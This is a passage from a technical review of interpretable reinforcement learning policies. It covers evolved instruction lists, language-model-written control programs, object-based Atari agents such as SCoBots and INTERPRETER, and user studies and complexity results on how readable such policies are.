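*Linear genetic programming* evolves a list of instructions instead of a tree. "Linear" refers to the order of the instructions, and the programs can still compute nonlinear functions by multiplying inputs. *Reinforced Linear Genetic Programming* (Mukhammadnaim, 2023), a bachelor's thesis that appeared online in January 2026, applied the method to CartPole-v1 and MountainCar without a neural network.

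Each instruction changes a stored number, called a register, by halving it or by adding, subtracting or multiplying by another number. There is one register per action and one spare, and the agent takes the action whose register ends up highest. If the registers start at zero, four instructions are enough for the one-line CartPole rule. Three add θ to the "right" register and one adds θ̇ to it, while the "left" register stays at zero.

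Mukhammadnaim allowed up to 23 instructions on CartPole and 10 on MountainCar. A second version used Q-learning to decide which action each register should stand for. These are the scores of the best program in the final population, averaged over 100 runs:

| Task | Without Q-learning | With Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | 466 | 213 |
| MountainCar | −106 | −114 |

The thesis counts both CartPole results as solutions because it uses the threshold of 195, which belongs to the shorter v0 task. Neither average reaches v1's threshold of 475.

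Q-learning could add little to these programs because it only relabels their registers, and evolution can get the same effect by changing which register an instruction writes to. In Custode and Iacca's trees, by contrast, it finds an action for each leaf, and different leaves cover different states. Q-learning also adds noise here, since the CartPole agent initially took random actions 70% of the time and, with a learning rate of 0.99, each new result almost erased the previous estimate. Mukhammadnaim had tuned the other settings for the version without Q-learning and acknowledged that this may have put the version with it at a disadvantage.

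### Programs assembled from a language model's fragments

Random changes rarely turn a short program into a useful longer one. A language model trained on a great deal of code can generate better pieces. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate pieces of policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two sides gather resources, train units and fight. The policies are written in a small programming language with commands such as `harvest` and `attack`.

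InnateCoder uses the language model to generate 120 complete programs before the agent starts to play, then cuts them into fragments. Each fragment is an option in the standard sense because it can control the agent for several steps. To remove duplicates, Moraes and colleagues ran the fragments on several hundred game states and kept one from each group that produced the same actions in every state.

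The search starts with a random program and creates 1,000 variants, each with one part replaced. The new part is usually a fragment from the language model and sometimes random code. The search moves to the best variant and repeats the process until no variant is better than the current program, then starts again from another program.

The language model's own programs played badly, so the search was essential. With fragments from the language models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the final programs had a winning rate of 73% against RAISocketAI, a deep reinforcement learning agent that had won an earlier MicroRTS competition and had a larger training budget. Draws count as half a win. The rate was 70% with fragments from Llama alone and 36% with fragments from GPT-4o alone. Each rate comes from only nine programs, and the learning curves showed no significant difference between the two models, so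 much of the gap between Llama and GPT-4o may be chance.

Moraes and colleagues also trained PPO for 300 million steps on one map, and InnateCoder won more than 70% of the matches against it. Training PPO took about three days with a GPU, while InnateCoder needed less than 36 hours on a single CPU. Against a system that combines PPO and programs, InnateCoder tied on four of ten tasks with Karel, a simulated robot in a grid, and won on the other six.

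Two of the printed MicroRTS programs have 14 and 23 lines. The longer one beat all three recent competition winners, and Moraes and colleagues could explain parts of it. For example, it trains workers and long-range units only while no enemy is close. But a reader has to know that when one loop is inside another, the inner loop's commands get higher priority, which is unusual in a programming language. The program is also short partly because the language's designers had already written the difficult parts, such as finding a path to the enemy, which a command like `attack(Closest)` does not show.

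### Language models that write the whole policy

By 2026, language models could write strong policies. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that shows a language model images of a policy's failures and asks it for better versions. The resulting programs performed about as well as PPO on two standard control tasks.

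In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a Python policy and revise it up to 20 times, based on one episode of play each time. A weak program for Atari Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to the ball's predicted height five time steps later and halved the margin of error. The score then rose from −8 to 18, by which point the agent had played only 25,312 steps.

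On six Atari games, these programs beat PPO after 20 million steps on three and lost on the other three, including Pong. The programs' scores are the best single episodes from each run, which favours lucky episodes. Revisions often made the programs worse, and 72% of episodes scored below the best earlier one in the same run.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each task. The agent could read the exact physics and rewards before writing a policy, then test and revise it for up to 1,600 episodes. These are its average returns on two versions of LunarLander and two of BipedalWalker, all with continuous actions:

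| Task | Program, with source code | Program, without source code | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 289.6 | 291.4 | 228.4 |
| LunarLander with wind | 277.6 | 280.8 | 148.4 |
| BipedalWalker | 295.6 | 236.0 | 208.8 |
| BipedalWalker with obstacles | −13.4 | −28.2 | −95.9 |

The programs beat ordinary deep reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks, including several StarCraft battles. DreamerV3, a deep method that learns its own world model, outperformed the programs on both BipedalWalker tasks. Readable policies have advanced considerably on LunarLander, which had been too hard for SYMPOL's single-feature trees.

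Precise robot control is still difficult. With only recorded data from Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the agent's programs averaged 59.9 on a standard scale, compared with 80.6 for the deep method CQL. An earlier paper, *CAMEL* (2025), used a language model to write fixed MuJoCo controllers. It describes these controllers as potentially unstable, and human experts had to watch videos to choose the best ones.

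Ahmed and colleagues split the work for these robots. The language model wrote 14 terms, such as the body's tilt or the combined angle of the back leg's joints, and ARS found the weights that turn them into torques. The result is a linear map from 14 written terms instead of the raw state:

| Robot | Weights, raw state | Weights, written terms | Best score, raw state | Median score, written terms |
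|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 33 | 42 | 3,909 | 1,155 |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 84 | 6,722 | 3,959 |
| Walker2d | 102 | 84 | 11,389 | 1,389 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | 238 | 11,600 | 473 |

The raw-state scores are Mania and colleagues' best from many runs, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Even so, the written terms barely reduce the number of weights except on Humanoid, where the policy failed. The Humanoid robot earned 512 points of survival bonus at 5 points per step, so it fell after about 100 steps. The Hopper and Walker2d robots moved only 1.5 and 3.1 metres in 1,000 steps and earned much of their return by staying upright. Mania and colleagues had avoided this by removing the survival bonus during training, whereas Ahmed and colleagues describe fitting the weights to the full return.

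### How readable the written programs are

Excluding comments, the Pong program is about 20 lines long and a program for the game Flappy Bird is about 60. The HalfCheetah policy needs about 50 lines plus its 84 weights.

The Pong program is easy to follow, but one of its comments describes the ball's position about ten time steps ahead, while the code calculates it five steps ahead. Comments don't affect the program's actions, so they are a kind of post-hoc explanation and can mislead a reader who trusts them.

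The Flappy Bird program survived for 20,000 steps, the longest run the test allowed. It tests the bird's vertical speed in four places, but in three of them it does nothing whether or not the test succeeds. Speed affects the action only in a narrow band near the top of the screen. As with BASIL's rules, anyone can find this by reading closely, but a quick reading suggests that speed matters more than it does.

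Some of Zhang and colleagues' code is clearer. In one StarCraft battle, a long-range unit retreats if the nearest short-range enemy is within a distance of 2.8, or within 5.7 if the unit has recently fired. A player would recognise this as hitting and backing away, although the code does not include a reason for those distances.

Other code can be read as text but doesn't make the policy easy to understand. For HalfCheetah, the agent wrote a program that uses a statistical method called kernel ridge regression to compare the current state with recorded ones and combine their actions. The program learned from 10,000 recorded steps. A programmer can understand the method in a few minutes, but the policy is mostly stored data, as in CEC, and many stored states can influence each action.

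Written programs can also be brittle. In four grid-world tasks, Zhang and colleagues' programs succeeded every time, but success fell to 1% or less when the researchers reduced the agent's view from 7 × 7 squares to 5 × 5, because the code was written for the old format. The coding agent fixed the programs in one revision without playing again. Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of Flappy Bird and could often restore good play by adjusting the program's constants, but reversing gravity required different logic.

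### The network behind the program

A language model is itself a neural network, far larger than the PPO networks in these comparisons. These agents use it only in training, so a person who reads a finished program sees everything that determines the action. They are evidence that short programs can play well, but not that an agent can learn to play well without neural networks. On the tasks where they succeed, ARS and Mukhammadnaim's programs are evidence that an agent can learn this way.

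Unlike the teacher in distillation, the language model has usually not been trained on the task, and the program it writes doesn't have to copy a policy that may be too complex for it to reproduce. But the model's training text may include other people's solutions. On LunarLander, Zhang and colleagues' agent did just as well without the source code, which suggests that the model had already learned a good deal about the task. Gymnasium's source files for LunarLander and BipedalWalker also contain hand-written controllers. The BipedalWalker controller uses a speed threshold of 0.29, and so did the agent's early program for that task, before a revision lowered it to 0.22. The agent may therefore have started from that controller.

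This matters most for claims about how little experience these methods need. On LunarLander, the coding agent reached the target score after 20,316 steps, compared with about 2.1 million for PPO. That count excludes everything the language model learned beforehand, and the same way of counting gives zero steps for Xiao's hand-written MountainCar formula.

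## Agents that play Atari games from lists of objects

A readable rule is of little use if its inputs have no clear meaning. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, and a tree could test whether the pixel in row 120, column 80 is brighter than some value. A reader can follow that test but can't tell from the result whether the pixel belongs to a ball, a brick or a paddle. The ball also moves between frames, so the tree would need separate tests for most of its possible positions.

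An agent can instead receive a list of objects and their positions, rather than pixels. For example, the ball may be at a horizontal position of 80, having been at 78 one step ago, while the paddle is at 60. The ball is then 20 pixels to the right of the paddle and moving right at 2 pixels per step. The single test "is the ball to the right of the paddle?" works wherever they are on the screen.

Trees need such distances and speeds in the list. A neural network can subtract one position from another, but a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate the comparison with many thresholds. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained object-based agents on nine Atari games with and without these distances and speeds. Without them, the neural networks did clearly worse on only one game, but the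 trees did worse on six.

### Where the list comes from

Many of these agents get the list from the game's memory, where the console stores the objects' positions. OCAtari, a software library, translates the stored values into a list. The library makes almost no errors and uses no neural network, so a person can trace a decision tree's choice from the memory to the action. But the agent isn't playing from the screen, and a robot with a camera has no memory that already contains the positions of the objects around it.

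A programmer can also write code that finds the objects in the image, for example by looking for pixels that differ from the background. A person can read this code too, but it may work for only one game, and the programmer decides in advance which objects matter.

A trained network can detect objects in a wider range of images, but the agent needs that network whenever it acts, and a reader can't tell whether its detections are right. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Neural policies trained with these errors played about as well as those trained without them on every game except Kangaroo. The errors might affect trees more, because a small error can push a number across a threshold.

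Any of these lists can leave out something important. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Seaquest, where the player's submarine has a limited oxygen supply. If the list omits the oxygen level, no policy can respond to it. A reader who doesn't know what the list contains might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to ignore oxygen.

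### How Kolonin's Breakout agent learns

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. The player scores points for each broken brick and loses one of five lives for each missed ball. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) describes an agent that plays this game without a neural network.

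Hand-written code finds the ball and paddle in the image and gives the agent only their horizontal positions. A state consists of these positions, the agent's last action, and whether the agent has just scored or lost a life. One state doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the agent looks up its last two states in memory. For each pair it has met, the memory lists the states that came next, how often each one came next, and a utility.

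Kolonin calls the learning rule "global feedback". When the agent scores, it raises the utility of every transition since the previous feedback by the same amount. When it loses a life, it lowers them all. Suppose that amount is 1 and the memory contains these invented records for one pair of states:

| Action in the next state | Times a score followed | Times a lost life followed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
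| Left | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The agent picks the next state with the highest utility and takes the action stored in it, which is "left" in this example. The utility is a total, not an average, so an action with ten scores and seven lost lives would also have a utility of 3.

Crediting every move equally would work badly in a game with long gaps between rewards, because a good early move would be penalized for a late mistake. In Breakout, the gap is often a single trip of the ball down to the paddle and back up to the bricks. The game's events also determine how far back the credit goes, whereas AO2's designers had to choose the length of its trace.

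If the memory doesn't contain the current pair of states, the agent uses the most similar stored pair, provided the similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.9. Otherwise, it acts at random. It measures similarity with *cosine similarity*, which compares the proportions between numbers rather than their differences. Suppose the ball moves from 40 to 42 while the paddle stays at 60, and a stored case has the ball moving from 60 to 62 with the paddle at 40. If the positions are in pixels from the left edge and the other entries are small, the similarity is about 0.92. The agent could then treat the two cases as alike, although the paddle has to move left in the first and right in the second.

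### Scores and training cost on Breakout

The agent's scores depend heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Across 30 seeds, its average over the first 1,000 games ranged from 3 to 30 points, compared with 31 for a human player. In Kolonin's earlier runs, which did not use a fixed seed, some agents averaged more than 400 points and occasionally reached the maximum of 864.

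Kolonin compares the agent's better runs with published results for deep reinforcement learning, including those of Rainbow-IQN, which extends DQN, and MuZero, which plans ahead with a model it has learned.

| Agent | Training frames | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kolonin's agent | 30 million | 120 |
| Kolonin's agent | 41 million | 196 |
| DQN | 5.4 or 50 million | 168 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 50 million | 122 |
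| Rainbow-IQN | 200 million | 175 |
| MuZero | – | 864 |

The paper gives two figures for DQN's training, 50 million and 5.4 million. The new agent learned faster than DQN if the first is right, but far more slowly if the second is. The agent's scores come from favourable seeds, and Kolonin chose most of its settings by testing them on the best of the 30.

The deep agents also had a harder task, because they had to learn to locate the ball from pixels. Kolonin acknowledges that the hand-written detection may give an unfair advantage. A better comparison would give DQN the same two positions.

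With those positions, a person can write a good policy. Kolonin's hand-written rule for hitting the ball averaged 553 points over 100 games. When the agent filled its memory by recording games played with that rule, it averaged 544 without further learning. The memory can therefore hold a strong policy, but the agent rarely finds one by itself.

Training needs little equipment but is slow. The whole study took about six weeks on two laptops. At the reported speed of 100 to 200 frames per second, 41 million frames take roughly two and a half to five days.

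As with AO2 and CEC, the reader has to work out any general strategy from the stored records. Kolonin suggests looking for patterns in the graph of transitions, which would give a post-hoc explanation.

### The shortcut in Pong

Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, provides the best example of what reading a policy can reveal. Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, which take objects from the game's memory and calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to play from these numbers, and VIPER then copies its policy into a decision tree, so SCoBots use a network only during training.

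The researchers read the Pong tree and found that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated.

To check this reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the trees and ordinary deep agents fell to the scores of random play. *Importance maps*, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect a network's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles. This made the deep agents' play look sensible, because the maps showed which objects mattered but not how the networks used them.

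After reading the tree, the researchers suspected a specific shortcut, and tests on the altered game confirmed it. They then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. The new agent scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the original, so the shortcut had not been necessary.

People also guided SCoBots on other games by choosing which numbers to include and sometimes adding rewards:

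| Game | SCoBots, no guidance | SCoBots, guided | PPO from pixels | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

SCoBots did well against PPO overall, but much of the gain on Skiing came from extra rewards for approaching the flags and going faster. PPO is also a weak baseline here because it trained for 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual amount, on a version of the games that randomly repeats actions. On an older version without these repeats, PPO scored 13,297 on Kangaroo.

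### Programs that people can edit

Kohler and colleagues took the idea of correcting a policy further. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a trained network into a short Python program. It collects examples with VIPER's procedure or plain DAgger, but its trees can also test the difference between two numbers, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball. It drops numbers that never change, which reduced the list for Seaquest from 172 numbers to 54. Once the network is trained, copying it takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

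The researchers tested INTERPRETER on eight Atari games, using objects read from the game's memory. Programs with 16 nodes beat the PPO network on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat it on six of the eight games. They clearly failed on Tennis, although splitting the game into two situations and writing a 32-node program for each improved the score. Even large trees scored far below the networks when they tested only one number at a time.

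The printed Pong program has six tests and scores 15.5 out of a possible 21. In words, with approximate positions, it is:

- Is the paddle well above the ball?
  - Yes: is the ball near the opponent's edge?
    - Yes: move up
    - No: is the paddle very far above the ball?
      - Yes: move down
      - No: stay
  - No: is the ball in the opponent's half?
    - Yes: is the opponent's paddle above a certain height?
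      - Yes: move down
      - No: move up
    - No: do the ball and paddle meet two further conditions?
      - Yes: move up
      - No: stay

The test on the opponent's paddle is another form of the shortcut. Kohler and colleagues edited the program to test the ball's height instead of the opponent's. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and it kept its score when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Unlike the repair to SCoBots, this edit required no retraining.

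A second edit changed the agent's goal. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the agent had learned to shoot enemies and rarely brought the divers it collected to the surface. The researchers added one rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver on board. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

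The rest of the Seaquest program is harder to understand. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between two numbers remain readable because they represent distances. But one test subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height, and the result is not a distance. The person who added the diver rule didn't need to understand this test, because the new rule overrides everything below it.

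The same problem is clearer in a farming example, where a human expert's policy applied fertiliser in amounts of 27, 35 and 54 on days 39, 45 and 80 after seeding. INTERPRETER copied the policy with 100% accuracy, but its program compares differences such as "nitrogen minus days since planting", which are much harder to follow than the expert's three dates. Even an exact copy in a readable language can therefore make a simple rule hard to see.

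### What the user study measured

Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to compare INTERPRETER's Pong program with policies from three other methods: a list of rules from SCoBots, logical rules from NUDGE and polynomial equations from INSIGHT. They rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which inputs mattered, follow how it chose actions, trust it and correct it. INTERPRETER had the highest ratings, followed by NUDGE.

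The ratings show which policy looked easiest to work with. The instructions told participants that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and the researchers didn't test whether participants could predict an agent's action or find a fault in a policy. They could have asked, for example, whether anything in the Pong program would fail if the opponent stopped moving. Participants also had to give their names, which may have led some of them to rate the researchers' method more favorably.

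### Learning the rules of the game

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns rules for predicting what will happen, whereas INTERPRETER's programs contain rules for choosing actions. Despite the name, the agent's model is not a neural network. It builds on Drescher's schema mechanism, which also learned what each action leads to in a given context.

The agent receives a list of objects and their properties. A schema is a set of conditions, possibly including an action, that together predict a change or a reward at the next step. For example, a schema might predict a reward when the ball is moving up and directly below a brick. The agent expects an event if any schema that predicts it applies.

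To learn schemas, the agent looks for a combination of conditions that explains some events without predicting any that didn't happen. It removes unnecessary conditions, adds the schema to the model and repeats the process on the events it still can't explain. To act, it finds a reward that seems reachable within the next few steps and works backwards through the schemas to the actions that lead to it.

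Kansky and colleagues trained the agent on a small version of Breakout and then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with the deep agent A3C, which they trained on the standard game:

| Version of Breakout | Schema Networks | A3C, image and objects | A3C, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.3 | – | – |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 11.1 | 0.6 |
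| Wall in the middle | 35.2 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 21.4 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −0.1 | −17.5 | −39.4 |

The schemas carried over because the ball and bricks behaved the same way in every version. Giving A3C the same kind of object information helped it in two versions, but it was still far behind, so the schemas' advantage didn't come from the object list alone. However, A3C had trained for only 200,000 frames, and the table doesn't include its score on the standard game, so a reader can't tell how much skill it lost when the game changed and how much it had never learned.

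The method depends heavily on a perfect list of objects, which Kansky and colleagues assumed a separate vision system would provide. Their version of Breakout contained no randomness. The learning procedure fails if the same situation leads to different outcomes, so they removed such contradictions from the data.

As with Drescher's schemas, a person can check each prediction, but the schemas don't directly contain the agent's strategy. To predict the agent's next action, a person would have to repeat its search through possible futures.

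### Simplified games and current scores

Other object-based agents don't transfer as well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on easier versions of Atari games, such as a road-crossing game with all the cars stopped. In a user study, people improved on 13 of the 15 games, while most agents' scores fell sharply. SCoBots' scores fell the least, by about 20% overall. Changes of colour hardly affected the object-based agents, but most changes to the gameplay caused large losses.

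*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for Seaquest and Kangaroo. Its agent, NEXUS, uses a few readable rules to choose between skills such as "fight enemies" and "surface", and a neural network carries out each skill. BlendRL combines logical rules with a neural policy. The simplified games contain no enemies.

| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest, simplified | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, simplified |
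|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 0 | 550 | 150 |
| SCoBots | 1,055 | 0 | 2,777 | 0 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 113 | 1,522 | 1,967 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 24,756 | 1,956 | 1,944 |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 2,229 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 449 |

PPO also received object lists here, so the table compares policies more fairly than Kolonin's comparison. The SCoBots scores come from earlier papers that used a different version of the games and less training. The spread in BlendRL's results on simplified Seaquest was larger than their average. All the scores on ordinary Seaquest are far below the human score of 20,182, although the best deep methods have passed human scores on every Atari game.

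When Seaquest has no enemies to shoot, points presumably come only from rescuing divers, which PPO and SCoBots had not learned to do reliably. NEXUS had a rule for rescuing them. A language model drafted NEXUS's rules from the game's manual, and the researchers adjusted them, so part of its advantage comes from instructions that PPO never received.

The rules in NEXUS only determine which neural network is in control. Emunds and colleagues chose this design because rules for individual movements become too long to read. As an example, they print a SCoBots decision tree for Pong with about 30 tests, at least four of which lead to the same action whatever the answer. For Seaquest, NEXUS needs four rules with four conditions and NUDGE needs 16 rules with 46 conditions, but NUDGE's rules determine each movement.

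## Tests of whether readable policies are understood

Researchers usually support a claim that a policy is readable by counting its parts, such as the conditions in a set of rules or the leaves of a tree. These counts don't show that anyone understands the policy. Ringer and Tokic, who also counted leaves, wrote that the trees researchers extract from neural networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably.

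*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) is a typical recent case. It presents short programs that pick a scheduling rule at each step, and describes them as more interpretable than neural policies because a user can step through a few conditions. One of these conditions is

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AO is high when many operations are available, and ST is high when operations vary a lot in length. If the sum is positive, the program prioritizes the job with the most work remaining. Anyone can calculate the sum, but only an experiment could show whether a planner could use it to predict or correct the schedule. The paper leaves studies with people to future work.

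### Computing time and file size as measures of readability

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so in their 2025 study Kohler and colleagues looked for a substitute. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 policies, including linear maps, decision trees and much smaller networks. They then measured each policy's return, its computing time per decision and the size of its program.

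The researchers rewrote every policy as plain Python to make the measurements comparable. Neural networks normally run on libraries that do thousands of multiplications at once, so timing the original code would partly measure the library's quality. In the rewritten programs, every comparison, multiplication and addition is a separate step, roughly as it would be for someone working on paper.

Trees did best on time, but small networks could do better on size. These two invented policies for LunarLander, which has eight inputs and four actions, show why:

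| Policy | Numbers it contains | Work for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree with 128 leaves | 127 thresholds | 7 comparisons |
| Network with two hidden layers of 4 units | 76 weights | 64 multiplications, plus additions |

For each decision, the tree uses only the tests on one path, while the network uses all its weights. But the tree's program contains 127 tests and 128 actions, and the network's has only 12 sums.

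No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best trade-off on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. The LunarLander result is consistent with the trouble SYMPOL's trees had there because each test used only one feature. On Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, no readable policy reached the threshold.

Nobody read any of the 40,000 policies as part of the study, so the results depend on how well computing time and file size approximate human effort. A computer takes about as long to multiply −30.83 by 0.05 as to check which is larger, but multiplying takes a person longer. The measures also ignore meaning. A test on the pole's angle scores the same as a test on a number that nobody can interpret, and renaming a variable from `x3` to `pole_angle` makes the file larger even though it helps the reader.

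Every policy in the study copied a neural network, so the failures on Seaquest don't rule out a good readable policy for the game. A tree that learns from reward might do better than a tree of the same size that copies a network, as OMDT's trees did on the frozen lake.

### Asking people to trace a policy

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three CartPole policies: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. Each participant traced every policy to work out what it would do in five states. The researchers timed the participants and asked them to rate each policy's readability and usefulness from 1 to 7.

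Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. Both effects were large. The statistic for the ratings, F(2, 28) = 19.12, implies that the type of policy accounted for about 58% of the variation, after allowing for people who gave high or low ratings throughout. The statistic for the times was 26, and the maximum of 30 would mean that the three policies ranked in the same order of speed for every participant.

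The published results don't include the number of correct predictions, so they show that people worked faster with the tree and the list, but not that people understood them better. The tree and the list were working policies that averaged 499.5 and 414.4 steps on CartPole. Silva and colleagues had simplified the network by reducing its weights to two values to make the arithmetic easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

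Even the full network was a simple policy, though its layout was complicated. It had no hidden layers or activation functions, so it could compute only weighted sums. Someone could have rewritten it as one sum of four terms and a constant, much like the one-line CartPole rule. The study therefore compared ways of presenting a policy as much as types of policy.

Qian and colleagues ran a larger study in 2026, with 50 participants and a tree for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree chooses actions by comparing features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, with thresholds. In the paper's example, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is 6.81 (above 0.81), feature 7 is 0 (below 1.97), and feature 11 is 11.71 (below 20.08). Participants answered four questions of this kind and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

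A person could answer all four questions correctly by comparing a few numbers, without knowing that the game involves a maze or ghosts. The study's participants could simulate the policy, in Lipton's sense, but this did not tell them why the agent moved as it did. Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation.

The study's questions also don't match the tree printed in the paper. The tree tests feature 13 first, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, and most of these values are in the thousands. The participants may have worked with an earlier version of the tree. Qian and colleagues present the answers, times and trust ratings only as charts. The returns they report come from full trees, but the printed trees stop after three levels.

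In the user study of INTERPRETER by Kohler and colleagues, participants gave opinions but did not predict what the agent would do. No participant in any of the three studies was asked to find a fault in a policy or to say what the agent would do over a whole episode.

### When a visible formula makes mistakes harder to notice

One reason to want a readable policy is that a person might notice when it is about to do something wrong. The best evidence on this comes from studies of single predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

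Some participants saw the model's formula with all its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same price, with one exception. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

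People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They were no more likely to follow those predictions, although participants would have done better on average by accepting them. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. This difference in confidence had no effect on how closely they followed the model.

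The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

Seeing the formula had a small effect on corrections. Based on the published statistics, it accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's answers in the first experiment and 3% in the second. By comparison, whether people had the visible two-feature formula accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in how well they guessed the model's predictions in the first experiment.

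Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms nearly eliminated the disadvantage, apparently because people had been attending to the formula instead of the apartment.

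Something similar could happen with a policy. A rule that pushes the cart left when 3θ + θ̇ is negative ignores the cart's position. A supervisor who checks that the sum is negative may conclude that the agent is right to push left, and miss that the cart is about to leave the track.

But the participants in these experiments were members of the public who judged one prediction at a time. The researchers who found the shortcut in the SCoBots tree for Pong were experts who had time to study the whole policy and could test their suspicion on an altered game. A readable policy may help people find faults before they use an agent, even if it doesn't help someone watching the agent's decisions.

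### How hard it is to answer questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared types of model without human participants. They asked how much computing it takes to answer certain questions about a model's decision, and called one type more interpretable than another if the answers were easier to compute. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and two possible outputs, so they could represent an agent that chooses between two actions.

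| Question | Decision tree | Linear rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision? | NP-complete | quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If these features stay fixed, how many states lead to a given decision? | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

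Here "quick" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other labels are classes of hard problems. Under standard assumptions, no method can solve every case of them quickly, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

The first question is quick to answer for a tree because a program can work upwards from the leaves. At each test, it finds the fewest features that would have to change for the state to reach a different decision. Following the branch the state already takes requires no change, and taking the other branch requires one. No feature appears twice on the same path in these trees, so the program can add up the changes. For a linear rule, the program changes the features with the largest effect first.

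Trees were easier than networks on all four questions, and linear rules were easier on three. The exception was counting, which is as hard for linear rules as for networks, although a program can quickly find a good approximation for a linear rule. Overall, neither trees nor linear rules were easier than the other. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found that both were also easier than networks on the question of how many features could change without changing the decision.

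Barceló and colleagues also found that, under further assumptions and with limits on how precise the weights can be, the smallest change is easier to find for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

These results support the common belief that trees and linear rules are easier to explain than networks, but they concern how worst-case computing time grows with model size. They don't show that VIPER's 9,757-node tree for HalfCheetah is easier to explain than a network with 76 weights. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they point out that the ranking depends on which questions are asked.

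Another problem, specific to policies, is that the questions don't account for the environment. The smallest change that would reverse a push may lead to a state that never occurs under the task's physics. The count also treats every combination of inputs as equally likely, although an agent may encounter only a few of them.

### Conditions that a path tests but the action doesn't need

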